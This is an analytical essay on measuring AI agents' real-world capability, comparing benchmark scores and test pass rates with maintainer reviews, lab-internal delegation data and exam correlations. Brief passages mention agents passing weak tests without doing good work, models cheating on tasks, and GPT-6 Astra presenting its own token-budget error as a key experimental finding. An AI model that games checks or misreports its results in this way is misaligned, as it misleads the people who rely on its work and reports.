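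When MirrorCode came out in June 2026, Claude Opus 4.7 had the top score, 56%, and every model failed on the most complex programs, according to The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days*. A fixed target and plentiful tests were therefore not enough to guarantee success. One attempt at a large program ran for the 19 days without human intervention and cost $2,600. The leading models of a year earlier would have scored about 30% and managed only simpler programs, such as a calendar utility, according to Import AI (2026). Newer models have since replaced Opus 4.7, so 56% is a minimum for the top score in late 2026.

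Memorization could have inflated the scores, because the original programs are open source and the models have probably read their code in training. Epoch AI screened the programs for signs of memorization and found that models rebuilt several without such signs and failed to rebuild some that had them. So memorization was not the main reason for success, though it may have helped. Three of the programs are private, which will make later scores easier to trust.

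### What a check is worth

An agent can use a reliable check to turn a small chance of success into a large one. Suppose each attempt at a problem independently has a 10% chance of success. The chance that at least one of 20 attempts succeeds is then 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%. If a program can identify a correct attempt, the agent solves the problem about 88% of the time, compared with 10% if someone picks an attempt at random. Real attempts are not independent, so the true gain is smaller. In METR's data, an agent's repeated runs at the same task usually all succeeded or all failed.

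The gain also depends on how often the check passes bad work. Suppose a test passes every good attempt and 5% of the bad ones. If 10% of 1,000 attempts succeed, it passes 100 good ones and 45 bad ones, so nearly a third of what passes is wrong. If only 1% succeed, it passes ten good ones and about 50 bad ones. The harder the problem is for the agent, the more accurate the check has to be. Lean passes practically no false proofs, so an agent can keep trying until its budget runs out. Ordinary software tests are much less strict, and an agent that keeps trying until they pass may end up with code that passes but is still wrong.

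### What the tests miss

METR measured the difference in *Research Update: Algorithmic vs. Holistic Evaluation* (2025). It had Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempt 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects, whose own developers had already completed them. The agent's code passed the projects' tests 38% of the time. METR's researchers then read the code and judged that none of it was ready for a maintainer, one of the people responsible for a project, to accept as it stood.

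The code that passed mostly did its central job, but it lacked adequate documentation or tests of its own, broke the project's formatting rules, or was hard to read and maintain. METR estimated that a person would need 20 to 30 minutes to fix a passing solution, about a third of the time needed to do the whole task. So the agent's work had some value, but the 38% pass rate was far higher than the share of tasks that needed no further work. The exact percentage matters little because the study covered only 18 tasks and one model.

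*Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main*, a larger study, followed in March 2026. A PR, or pull request, is a proposed change to a project, and merging it means accepting it. METR asked four maintainers from three of the projects in SWE-bench Verified, the benchmark of real software issues, to review 296 AI-written changes as they would in their normal work. METR estimated that the maintainers would reject about half of the changes that passed the benchmark's tests. Some had poor code quality, some broke other parts of the program, and some did not properly fix the issue.

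Maintainers are not perfectly consistent, so METR also had them review the original human solutions, all of which their projects had accepted. The maintainers approved only about two-thirds. The estimate of one half already accounts for this inconsistency.

The comparison with people is still somewhat unfair, because a human contributor usually gets comments from a maintainer and sends an improved version, while the agents had only one try. METR therefore did not present the result as a fixed limit on what agents can do. The agents also dated from mid-2024 to late 2025, and later models may write code that maintainers like better.

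In both studies, a program could check part of the work. The tests covered what the code did, but people also cared about other qualities. Some of those could be checked automatically too. For example, before finishing, an agent can run a program that enforces formatting rules. It is harder to test whether a change will be easy to maintain in two years.

### Designing evaluations and rating arguments

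METR moved further from automatic checking in its update of 20 November 2026. Alongside the longer software tasks, Kinniment and colleagues included tasks that depend on judgment and matter for AI research. In one task, a model has to design a new evaluation of AI systems that METR could use in its own research, and METR staff read and score the designs.

METR's staff did not consider any AI-designed evaluation useful, according to Newsroom America, which summarizes coverage by MIT Technology Review. The same article says METR rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" and the models of a year earlier "clearly below the bar". These statements are hard to reconcile unless a design can meet the bar without being good enough for METR to use.

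Neither Newsroom America nor Faisal reports how designs by people scored, so it's hard to know how demanding the task is. Most ideas for new evaluations are probably not worth building, whether they come from people or models. In a fair comparison, METR's staff would score proposals from both without knowing which were which.

The other judged task, rating the quality of philosophical arguments, does have a human comparison, and models did worse than people. The task is probably Language Model Conceptual Argumentation (LMCA), a collection of arguments with ratings attached, which METR (2026) lists among five tasks it used to evaluate Claude Opus 5.5 in September. If so, a program can compute the score by comparing the model's ratings with those in the collection, but those ratings are still human judgments. Philosophers often disagree about arguments, so a model could lose points for a defensible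 rating that differs from the raters'.

METR has two tasks of this kind, so it can say little about how fast models are improving at judgment. Faisal also reports that most of the human times for the new, longer tasks are estimates, which makes the work-week horizon more uncertain.

### What METR saw in the Mythos models

METR's evaluations of Anthropic's most capable models include more detailed observations about open-ended work. In the first, METR tested Claude Mythos Preview on an unpublished machine-learning problem. According to a page of notes titled *METR*, the model rediscovered four of the five key insights, compared with two for Claude Opus 4.6. An experienced engineer would have needed several days to a week to find, build and test those four. But the model judged the quality of ideas poorly, tested its hypotheses too little and drew overconfident conclusions.

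In June, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks. The model solved some that no public model had solved before, though it occasionally misread nuanced instructions. On a separate, more open-ended research task, it chose poorly which measures of success to focus on and which information to prioritize. METR concluded that Mythos 5 probably could not "fully and reliably automate" research and development for frontier projects lasting several weeks.

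A benchmark normally comes with a measure of success, so the agent doesn't have to choose one. In the pipeline project, the analyst first had to decide what would count as a fix, such as old weeks matching the published figures. If she had chosen badly and aimed only to bring the waiting time back down, she could have met her target with the clocks still wrong.

METR has since tested this sort of work with a task named Sunlight, in which an agent carries out open-ended research and writes a report. The September evaluation of Claude Mythos 5.1 included this task. Anthropic also gave METR (2026) the model's scores on 212 benchmarks, but METR still sent the company a questionnaire and interviewed a staff member, which suggests that the scores were not enough to show what the model could do in real research.

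METR (2026) limited its praise of Claude Mythos 5.2, calling it "a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on verifiable tasks". It based this mainly on a constrained version of the NanoGPT speedrun and information from Anthropic. METR was uncertain but thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research and development. Anthropic could review and edit the text, although METR approved the final version. METR made these observations in September, before it had the internal information it used for a fuller assessment of Anthropic, published in November.

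### Is training the reason?

The usual explanation for this pattern is reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks and is rewarded when it succeeds, which makes the successful behavior more likely. Newsroom America relays the argument that this training has driven the gains in programming and mathematics, because software can check the answers. Reinforcement learning is harder to use when success is vague or takes a long time to become clear, as with a new research direction.

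The argument is plausible because experts take much longer than computers to check results. Suppose training takes 100,000 attempts. A computer can run 100,000 short tests in about a day. If an expert spent half an hour marking each attempt, that would take 50,000 hours, or about 25 working years. Developers can have another model do the marking, but then the trained model may learn to get high marks without doing good work, just as an agent can learn to get past a weak test.

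The explanation fits the Mythos results and the gap in METR's November update. But those results would look the same if agents had learned judgment equally well and could use it less effectively without feedback. TasteVal helps a little to distinguish these explanations because it compares Claude Opus 5.0 with and without access to the score, while its training stays the same. The model seemed to do worse when it could not see the score, though the difference may have been chance.

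A stronger objection comes from METR's 2025 results. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* points out that no model in those results succeeded on more than 30% of the messier half of the tasks that take people a minute or longer. A program scored all of these tasks, clean or messy, so agents struggled with messy work even when the result could be checked automatically. Messier tasks also tend to be longer, which explains part of the low success rate, but Kwa and colleagues found that agents did worse on them even when length was equal.

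Missing context is one rival explanation. Maintainers know conventions and plans that nobody has written down, and METR's staff know which evaluations they have already tried. An outside expert would also lack this information, which is why experienced contractors were far slower than the maintainers when working on METR's own code. Missing context probably explains some of the rejected code in the two METR studies. It explains the philosophical arguments less well, since a reader can usually assess an argument from its text.

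Vague instructions could also explain the failures, because people often leave a goal unclear when they can't state a test for it. Mythos 5's failures only partly fit this explanation. The model sometimes misread nuanced instructions it had been given. On the research task, deciding what to measure was part of the job, so whoever wrote more precise instructions would have raised the model's score by doing some of the research for it.

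The third rival explanation is that human graders are noisy. They certainly are, since the maintainers rejected a third of the solutions that their own projects had accepted. But random disagreement among graders should lower the scores of people and models alike. It can't explain why AI changes did worse than human ones after METR adjusted for this noise, unless the graders also held AI work to a higher standard. Noise matters more for METR's evaluation-design task, because the published reports include no human designs for comparison.

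None of these explanations has had much predictive success so far. The LessWrong post *Exploring the capabilities spike with METR's time horizon* tested popular theories about which tasks suit AI and found little clear signal. Its author suggests several reasons the analysis might have missed a real effect. It described each task with simple yes-or-no features, and errors in the human completion times could have made the results less clear. Models also score zero when they cheat, even on tasks they might have solved honestly.

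Agents go much further when they get frequent, accurate feedback toward a fixed target, and test pass rates overstate how much of their work people will accept. The existing evidence does not establish that AI succeeds only where a machine can check the result. It is also unknown how much of the remaining gap comes from training. Researchers could find out by giving one agent several versions of the same software issue, varying whether it can run tests, whether it is told the maintainers' unwritten rules, and whether the goal is described briefly or in detail. Without knowing which version the agent had received, the maintainers would then review its solutions alongside those of outside programmers who had worked under the same conditions.

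## How do agents fare on work delegated in real workplaces?

People at work hand agents whatever they need done, often with loose instructions and no scoring rule. OpenAI tracks its own researchers' use of coding agents and has published unusually detailed data on the results. Its *Research acceleration* (2026), released on 18 November, estimates how often agents finished a delegated research task without anyone stepping in. On tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. On tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026).

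### How OpenAI estimated length and success

OpenAI sorted the tasks by an estimate of how long a person would need, whereas METR times people on at least some of its tasks. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), an earlier report from 6 September with the same main title, the company judged success by having an AI classifier look for evidence of how each task had turned out, and it dropped the tasks whose outcome was uncertain. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) notes that OpenAI updated this method for the November comparison.

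Dropping uncertain cases can change the measured success rate a lot. If a classifier could judge only 80 of 100 tasks and found 37 successes among them, the reported rate would be 46%, but the true rate for all 100 could be anything from 37% to 57%. Success is also easier to establish for code that passes its tests than for an analysis whose value nobody knows yet.

Agents' rate of unaided success varied widely by kind of work. From 1 August to 18 October, they succeeded on 79% of jobs that involved watching a model's training run for problems, but only 25% of jobs that involved writing the code that runs finished models for users. Monitoring mostly means reading measurements and reporting anything odd, while code that serves a model has to be both correct and fast on specialized hardware. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports the 25% as a 75% failure rate, which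 is too harsh because the 75% would include a task where a researcher corrected the agent once and then used its code.

These differences also make the trend hard to interpret. Suppose agents had not improved at all, and always succeeded on 79% of monitoring jobs and 25% of serving-code jobs. If monitoring made up 10% of their jobs in March and 40% in October, and serving code made up the rest, their overall success rate would still rise from 30% to 47%. OpenAI cautioned that researchers may have changed what they assigned, and in its September data monitoring was one of the uses that had grown notably since January. But researchers were also assigning longer and higher-level tasks, which would lower the rate. Sorting tasks by length removes only some of these effects, since a four-hour task can be easy or hard. Better agents probably account for some of the doubling, but the data can't show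 how much.

### An intern with supervision

In the September report, OpenAI also announced that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern". It meant a system that handles "well-defined research tasks under human direction", including some that would take a skilled person several days. Yet in October, agents finished only about a third of the four-to-eight-hour tasks on their own.

The two statements are compatible because an intern gets help. Over the six months before the September report, somebody had intervened at least once in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks. If that had still been true in October, agents would have completed over 70% of these tasks, counting those where somebody helped. The share needing help had probably fallen by then, so 70% is likely too high, but agents clearly get much more done when a researcher steers them. OpenAI gave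 no success rate in the announcement, so it is evidence that agents can do some tasks that take several days, but not of how often they succeed.

Some changes in the researchers' habits support OpenAI's claim without relying on a classifier. Several teams held office hours to help colleagues troubleshoot experiments. Attendance declined during 2026, and one team stopped holding sessions. The number of posts in one of the main internal support channels also fell, and OpenAI knows of no other human-staffed channel where researchers could have taken their questions. Working out why an experiment has broken is similar to the pipeline analyst's four days of work.

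Agents did much less of the planning. High-level planning made up a minimal fraction of the text they produced, although counting text understates how much planning they did because plans are short. Researchers OpenAI interviewed criticized the agents' research judgment and complained of "AI slop". They credited people with the ideas behind GPT-6 Astra that they discussed, but said Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, had helped generate key insights for training GPT-6.2 Astra.

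### What a 46% success rate is worth

OpenAI's researchers use agents heavily despite the failures. At list prices, the median researcher's use in October would have cost $2,400 a day, and use at the 90th percentile $23,000 a day. In a survey, the median researcher said they would give up 40% of their team's headcount to keep the agents.

A person who delegates a task has to check the result and may have to do the task themselves if it is wrong. Leaving aside what the agent costs, delegating saves time on average if checking takes less than p × t, where p is the agent's success rate and t is the time the person would need to do the task. For a three-hour task, checking must take less than 45 minutes if the success rate is 25%, 83 minutes if it is 46%, and about two hours and 20 minutes if it is 79%. An agent that fails more often than it succeeds can therefore still be useful if its failures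 are easy to spot.

On 6 October OpenAI released a collection of mathematical results from an internal model. The next day it withdrew three manuscripts because a sign error had undermined an argument and the work that depended on it. It also revised 14 others that day, and made more fixes later in the month.

### Google and Anthropic use other measures

Google has also published data on agents' work inside the company, in the model card (a document about a model's abilities and risks) for Gemini 4 Argon. Naam converted both companies' data into time horizons at 80% success. The benchmark-based estimate for the leading models is 26.7 hours, which he calculates is 177 times Google's internal horizon and 133 times OpenAI's. By those ratios, the internal horizons are about nine minutes at Google and 12 minutes at OpenAI.

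Anthropic tracks how much of its AI research and development Claude "leads". For *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic collected about 15,000 tasks from its work records, Slack messages and other documents from July 2026. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) reports that Anthropic then grouped the tasks into 542 categories at several levels of detail and had Claude investigate how the work was done. A separate Claude model rated the work on a scale that Epoch AI had proposed, from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (no human involvement).

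Claude leads a task (level AL4) when it completes most of the task from a broad request while a person supervises. In one example from Anthropic, Claude diagnosed a broken pipeline, repaired and tested it, then asked an engineer whether to deploy the fix. Claude led 26% of the work in August, weighted by human working time, up from less than 1% in February. At least 90% of the work involved collaboration with AI or a higher level of AI involvement, but none of it ran without people.

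The scale may account for part of that steep rise, because the index would jump if Claude's share of many kinds of task rose from just under half to just over half. Claude also did the rating, so consistently generous ratings would inflate the result.

None of these measures can be converted into another. OpenAI's percentage covers only the tasks that researchers chose to delegate, while Anthropic's covers all the work it sampled. If a lab delegated 30 of every 100 hours of work to agents, and they finished 90% of that work unaided, the lab would score 90% on OpenAI's measure but about 27% on Anthropic's. A lab that delegated everything and often corrected its agents could score close to zero on OpenAI's measure and close to 100% on Anthropic's. Google's nine minutes is a task length at a fixed success rate, so it cannot be compared with either percentage.

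METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) found that Anthropic's models were improving on clearly defined benchmark tasks at 1.9 times the historical rate (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR judged that AI assistance with research probably explained most of the acceleration, but it had no controlled experiment to support this. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, so outsiders can't check METR's reasoning.

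### Do benchmarks exaggerate by a factor of 33?

Naam mainly argues that benchmark-based horizons overstate what agents can do in real research. At 80% success, the horizon inferred from benchmarks is 33 times as long as the one he derives from internal company data for OpenAI's models, and 41 times as long for Google's. He attributes the gap to real work being messier than benchmarks, whose designers favor tasks that a program can score. He also argues that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's internal horizon grew far more slowly from June to October than METR's trend would predict.

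As a rough check, the table places OpenAI's two task-length bands at their geometric midpoints, about 2.8 and 5.7 hours, and fits METR's curve through their success rates.

| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Unaided success, 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Unaided success, 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |
| Implied 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours |
| Implied 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

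The 80% horizon of 16 minutes for October is close to Naam's 12. On the same curve, an agent has about a 17% chance of finishing a three-day task alone. But 16 minutes is far shorter than any task in either band, so the estimate depends heavily on the slope of the curve. If agents had succeeded on 30% of the longer tasks instead of 35%, the 80% horizon would have been 36 minutes.

The 80% horizon hardly moved between March and October, which fits Naam's claim, but the 50% horizon grew 2.6-fold, doubling about every five months. That pace falls between METR's long-run trend of a doubling every seven months and its recent trend of one every 3.6 months. OpenAI's agents therefore became able to do much longer tasks some of the time, without becoming much more reliable on short ones. Any change in what researchers delegated would also affect these figures.

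Naam lists several objections to his comparison, including that he inferred the benchmark horizons from the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks. METR's November update put the best 50% horizon at about a work week. METR's 80% horizons have usually been four to six times shorter than its 50% ones, which would make the 80% horizon seven to ten hours rather than the 26.7 hours Naam inferred. That would be 33 to 50 times OpenAI's 12 minutes, not 133 times. His largest ratio is therefore too high, but the ratios of 33 and 41 remain plausible.

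The 33 and the 41 compare each company's results with benchmark estimates for its own models, so a lead by Anthropic would not explain them. Anthropic has not released comparable data and may be far ahead of the other two companies, which could explain a gap between OpenAI's results and the best model anywhere.

Some delegated tasks, unlike METR's, may be impossible, for example because the necessary data no longer exists. If a fifth of the tasks at OpenAI were impossible regardless of length, no agent could exceed 80% success, and a low 80% horizon would be a poor measure of its ability. On the possible tasks alone, the October success rates would be about 58% and 44%, and the 80% horizon would be 44 minutes, nearly three times the unadjusted figure. Impossible tasks could therefore explain a good part of the gap, but not all of the 33-fold difference.

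Users also choose what to delegate, which could bias the results in either direction, because they may hand over the jobs they expect an agent to manage or the ones they are stuck on. As agents improve, users tend to give them harder work, which hides some of the improvement. Users interrupt agents too, which does not happen in METR runs. A researcher who sees an agent going slightly wrong will often correct it at once instead of waiting to see whether it recovers, and the task then no longer counts as an unaided success.

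The two horizons may also differ in whose time they measure. METR times skilled people who are new to a project, and on METR's own code such people took five to 18 times as long as the maintainers. If OpenAI's estimates refer to researchers who already know the code, 12 minutes of their time could equal one to 3.6 hours on METR's scale. The 33-fold gap would then shrink to a twofold to sevenfold one, and adjusting for impossible tasks might close most of the rest.

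The internal data therefore don't establish that METR overstates the models' ability by a factor of 33, but they do support Naam's practical point. A manager who reads that agents have a time horizon of a work week might give one a six-hour job from her own team and let it work unsupervised. Based on OpenAI's October figures, the agent would succeed only about a third of the time.

### Epoch AI tries to automate its own staff

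In October, Epoch AI gave six models 11 tasks from its own work, such as designing graphics and drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). The models had to find the relevant context and use tools. Epoch AI scored the results with a rubric based on what it expects of its employees, where 100% would mean that it could hand the task over to AI.

In *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra did best, with an average of 65%. If a human employee had submitted the same work, every piece would have been rejected or sent back for revision. The models may also have met the easier requirements, so an employee could have more than a third of the work left to do. For instance, the models could suggest promising research directions but struggled to turn them into experiments that someone could carry out.

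When GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment to test some models, it allowed them too few tokens, so 22% of the runs could not return an answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. An employee who took over would have to find the mistake, rerun the experiment and rewrite the conclusion, which could take longer than starting over.

Agents generally did better on clearly defined work, such as coding and data analysis, than on work that required judgment or picking up a pattern from examples. When Epoch AI asked for a chart and supplied many examples of its style, Fable 5.1 included so much information that the chart was hard to read. One of Epoch AI's designers made a clean, simple chart from the same assignment.

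Epoch AI ran the test again in November with six models, including the newer Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of the six met Epoch AI's employee standard, although these two had the highest scores on Epoch AI's capabilities index.

That result depends partly on which tasks stay in the test. Epoch AI had removed a basic charting task because Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart in one try, and staff now partly automate that step in their daily work. If Epoch AI removes every task that agents learn to do, the test will always consist of tasks they fail. To estimate how much of its work agents can take over, Epoch AI would have to include the tasks it has dropped and weight every task by the time its staff spend on it.

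### Two tests of paid work

The Remote Labor Index and GDPval both test models on the kind of work people are paid to do, but have given very different results for the same model. The Remote Labor Index uses freelance projects in fields such as animation, architecture and game design. Human evaluators decide whether a client would accept the agent's work as at least as good as the professional's. A reader's comment below the post by Hong and colleagues gives early results on 240 projects in 23 fields. The best agent completed 2.5% of them to that standard, and GPT-5 completed 1.7%. About 46% of the failed projects were of unprofessional quality, and 36% were incomplete or malformed.

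Scores have since risen quickly. Anthropic reports that Claude Fable 5.2 completed 41.3% of projects in the company's own tests. If those tests used the same 240 projects, Fable 5.2 completed about 99, compared with about 43 for Fable 5.1.

OpenAI's GDPval, introduced in 2025, tests models on tasks from 44 occupations in the industries that contribute most to US economic output. Experienced professionals compare the model's work with a human expert's without knowing which is which. In OpenAI's results, GPT-5 matched or beat the expert on about 39% of tasks, and by the end of 2025 GPT-5.2 did so on about 71%.

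GPT-5 scored 39% on the GDPval tasks and 1.7% on the freelance projects. Some of the difference is because the freelance projects are longer. They took professionals about 29 hours on average, compared with about seven hours for the GDPval tasks. That is roughly two doublings in length, and on METR's tasks each doubling multiplied GPT-5's odds of success by 0.57. At that rate, 39% would fall to about 17%, which is still ten times GPT-5's score on the freelance projects.

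The rest of the difference probably comes from how the tests present and judge the work. In a GDPval task, much as in an exam question, somebody has already collected the relevant files and decided what the expert needs to produce, usually a document, spreadsheet or presentation. A freelance project more often requires the agent to produce video, sound or 3D models and to check that everything works together. An evaluator who compares two reports can prefer the agent's even if both have flaws, but a client can't use an animation with half the scenes missing.

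Each test also leaves out a lot of work, and people disagree about which work matters. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) think benchmarks should not choose fields by their share of the economy, as GDPval does. They expect the best models to have most of their effect in a few fields where customers can justify the price. Their benchmark, GDPx, has 206 tasks from 11 such fields, including chip design, biology and finance, and intentionally leaves out government and real estate. That makes sense for tracking the most expensive models, but an estate agent would learn very little from the scores. The overall ranking can mislead buyers even within the chosen fields. For example, GPT-6.2 Astra came first on GDPx in November but did badly at software engineering.

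## Do higher exam scores go with better project results?

Exam scores can show a buyer which of two models will do better on her projects without showing whether either is good enough to finish a particular project, which a manager needs to know before handing it over. In the invented example below, five systems take an exam and then attempt a project. The client accepts the work only if it meets every requirement.

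| System | Exam score | Project requirements met | Does the client accept it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 55% | 12% | No |
| B | 65% | 20% | No |
| C | 75% | 33% | No |
| D | 85% | 41% | No |
| E | 95% | 52% | No |

A correlation of 1 means that two scores rise together along a straight line, and a correlation of 0 means that they have no straight-line relationship. Here the correlation is above 0.99, so the buyer should choose system E, but the manager should give the project to a person. The correlation would be the same if every system's share of requirements met were ten percentage points lower, so it isn't enough to predict what share a system will meet. To predict that, the manager has to know how systems with similar exam scores did on projects like hers.

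### Exams and later work in people

*A Comprehensive Meta-Analysis of the Predictive Validity of the Graduate Record Examinations* (Kuncel, Hezlett and Ones, 2001) pooled 1,753 samples covering 82,659 graduate students. The Graduate Record Examinations (GRE) are American admission tests that include general tests of verbal and quantitative reasoning and subject tests in fields such as chemistry.

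| Later outcome | Verbal test | Quantitative test | Subject test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graduate grades | 0.34 | 0.32 | 0.41 |
| Completing the degree | 0.18 | 0.20 | 0.39 |
| Research productivity | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.21 |

The subject tests, which are the most like GPQA, predicted best, but all three tests predicted research productivity much less well than they predicted grades. Subject test scores accounted for about 17% of the variation in grades and 4% of the variation in research productivity (the squares of the correlations). Part of the drop may come from measuring productivity by the number of papers a student publishes, which also depends on the field, the supervisor and luck.

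These figures include a correction for testing only the students who got in. Admitted students have more similar test scores than applicants do, so other qualities largely decide which of them does better, and the test looks less useful than it is. Suppose the correlation among admitted students is r, and applicants' scores are spread u times as widely as theirs. The standard estimate of the correlation among all applicants is

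R = ru / √(1 + r²(u² − 1))

If r is 0.30 and u is 1.5, R is 0.43.

The size of this correction has changed the results of employment studies considerably. Schmidt and Hunter (1998), in *The Validity and Utility of Selection Methods in Personnel Psychology*, estimated the correlation with job performance at 0.54 for work samples, in which applicants do part of the job, and 0.48 for job knowledge tests. Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting Meta-Analytic Estimates of Validity in Personnel Selection*, argued that earlier researchers had corrected too much. Many studies had tested employees who had been hired on other grounds, so their scores were probably not much more alike than applicants' scores. The revised figures are 0.33 for work samples and 0.40 for knowledge tests.

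In people, a test of job knowledge predicts performance about as well as a sample of the work does, probably in part because people gain much of their job knowledge by working. An electrician who can explain why a circuit breaker keeps tripping has probably traced that fault in real houses, and she learned to plan a job and recover from mistakes during the same years. A model can learn the explanation from text. Developers also train models on agent tasks, but they decide how much of each kind of training a model gets, so its knowledge and its ability to complete projects need not develop together.

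Nearly everyone who takes an exam has some abilities that it doesn't test, such as remembering what they did yesterday. These shared abilities hardly affect which candidate does better, so studies of people can't show how much they matter. An AI agent may lack these abilities, so it can do well on an exam and still lose its notes halfway through a project.

### One number for many benchmarks

Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one number per model, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The method resembles the item-response theory that Nguyen and Fithian applied to METR's tasks. Each model has an ability C, and each benchmark has a difficulty D and a slope a. The model's expected score is

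1 / (1 + exp(−a(C − D)))

A model whose ability equals a benchmark's difficulty should therefore score 50%. Epoch AI estimates all these values together from the models' results. A benchmark counts as hard if models that do well on other benchmarks do badly on it. Scores near 0% or 100% are of little use for estimating ability, because models of very different ability can all get them.

Epoch AI set the scale arbitrarily, putting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. A model needs results on at least four benchmarks to get a score. In *The Epoch Brief* of 11 November 2026, Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart reported a record score of 174 for Claude Fable 5.2.

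According to Aigazine, the index accounts for 92% of the variation in METR's time horizons (R² = 0.92), but its predictions for single models can be well off. The index implied a horizon of 2.6 hours for Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.9 hours for Gemini 3 Pro. METR's first estimate for Opus 4.5 was about 4.8 hours, so the error was almost as large as the predicted difference between the two models. METR's estimate had a wide uncertainty interval, however, which included 2.6 hours.

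Over a longer period, the index has predicted time horizons well. When Epoch AI launched it, each five-point gain went with roughly a doubling of the time horizon. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra scores 166, which is 16 points above GPT-5. That gain corresponds to 3.2 doublings, or a ninefold increase. METR's January estimate for GPT-5 was 214 minutes, so GPT-6 Astra should have a horizon of about 33 hours. METR's November update estimated it at about a work week.

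Once calibrated, benchmark scores can therefore predict how well models perform as well as how they rank, but only on work similar to that used for the calibration. Horizons inferred from the index were far longer than those Naam derived from work delegated inside OpenAI and Google. The two models at the top of the index also fell short when Hong tested them on Epoch AI's own work.

The index also includes software-engineering benchmarks as well as exam questions, so some of its success in predicting results on METR's software tasks comes from testing similar skills. Anthropic publishes its own version with internal benchmarks added. *Predicting Time Horizon from Anthropic's Internal ECI* uses that version to estimate time horizons for Claude Mythos Preview and Claude Opus 4.7.

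### Everything improves with time

Epoch AI also compared 15 benchmarks in pairs, using rank correlation, which depends only on the order of the models. The median correlation was 0.79 for pairs from the same category, such as mathematics, and 0.68 for pairs from different categories. Some pairs had only five models in common.

Epoch AI warns that these figures depend heavily on when the models came out. METR's horizons cover models from GPT-2 XL (2019) to Claude Opus 4.5 (2025). Almost any test would rank models that far apart in the same order, which is also the order of their release.

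A university's admissions test looks weak because the university sees too narrow a range of students. A buyer who relies on a chart going back to 2019 has the opposite problem, because the chart covers too wide a range of models and makes the benchmark look strong. By the same formula, a correlation of 0.96 (an R² of 0.92) would fall to about 0.65 among models whose index scores are spread only a quarter as widely, provided that the scatter around the trend stayed the same.

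Release date can produce a correlation between unrelated skills. *SkillForgeBench (2026)*, which tests how reliably agents meet detailed requirements, found that three performance measures each had a correlation above 0.68 with release date. If exam scores and agent scores each had a correlation of 0.7 with release date, that alone would give them a correlation of 0.7 × 0.7, or 0.49, with each other. If their observed correlation were 0.73, adjusting for date would reduce it to (0.73 − 0.49)/(1 − 0.49), or 0.47.

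Whether to adjust for date depends on the question. Because newer models really are better, someone forecasting what next year's agents will do can use the unadjusted trend. A buyer comparing this month's models needs the adjusted figure, as does anyone asking whether training a model to do better on exams would by itself make it better at projects.

### Comparing models of similar age

Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, makes this adjustment using results on 12 benchmarks from Artificial Analysis' leaderboard on 6 July 2026. Eight of them, including GPQA and Humanity's Last Exam, test academic knowledge, scientific coding and similar skills. Zhu calls the other four "economic benchmarks" because they imitate paid work. These are GDPval, one test of command-line work and two tests of dealing with customers. The main analysis uses the 96 model configurations with results on all 12.

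Zhu used factor analysis to look for a small number of hidden abilities that could explain the correlations among benchmark scores. One factor accounted for 74.5% of the variation that the benchmarks shared, and release date explained about half of the differences between models on that factor. After Zhu adjusted every benchmark for release date, the factor's share fell to 59.6%. The size of this change is very uncertain, with a 95% interval from a rise of 5 percentage points to a fall of 33. Even so, models that did unusually well for their age on one benchmark tended to do so on others.

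The economic benchmarks did not form a separate factor under the rule Zhu set in advance. They grouped together when Zhu extracted three factors, but no statistical criterion supported using that many, and the factors were strongly correlated. This grouping is weak evidence that work-like tasks require a separate ability.

Zhu also tried to predict each economic benchmark from other information about the models. Release timing and model size explained 46% of the variation in scores, while a plain average of the other 11 benchmarks explained 77%, so benchmark results add a lot of information beyond timing and size. Using three factors instead of one average raised this to 81%. But the other 11 benchmarks always included the remaining three economic ones, so these results don't show how well exams alone predict work. Zhu notes that withholding all four economic benchmarks at once would be a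 sharper test.

Earlier studies found a similar common factor linked to model size instead of date. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2026) found that adjusting for the expected benefits of scale lowered the average correlation between tests from 0.64 to 0.48. Kearns also describes a study that found a general factor and a second factor for domain knowledge, reading and writing, which is some evidence that models' knowledge can vary separately from their general ability.

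A few direct comparisons of exams with agent tests give lower correlations. *AgentVQA (2026)* tests whether models understand images that agents have to act on. Model rankings on this test had a correlation of 0.59 with rankings on 150 questions from GPQA Diamond. Gemini 3.1 Pro came second on AgentVQA and fifth on GPQA. Luck could easily change the order on GPQA, because nearly all the models do well and there are only 150 questions.

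A short written test can apparently rank agents well if it covers the skills they need. AgentVQA's questions on spatial planning ranked 12 models in much the same order as an interactive test with physical tasks did, with a correlation of 0.895. The question format therefore does not seem to be the main obstacle to predicting project results.

*APTBench* (2025) found that general exams predict agent performance poorly. Leading models scored similarly on tests such as MMLU, but their scores on SWE-bench Verified ranged from about 20% to over 60%. As with admitted students, the similar exam scores make a weak correlation likely even if knowledge matters a great deal. A buyer comparing leading models therefore has good reason to ignore MMLU, but the finding doesn't show that an agent could manage without the knowledge MMLU tests.

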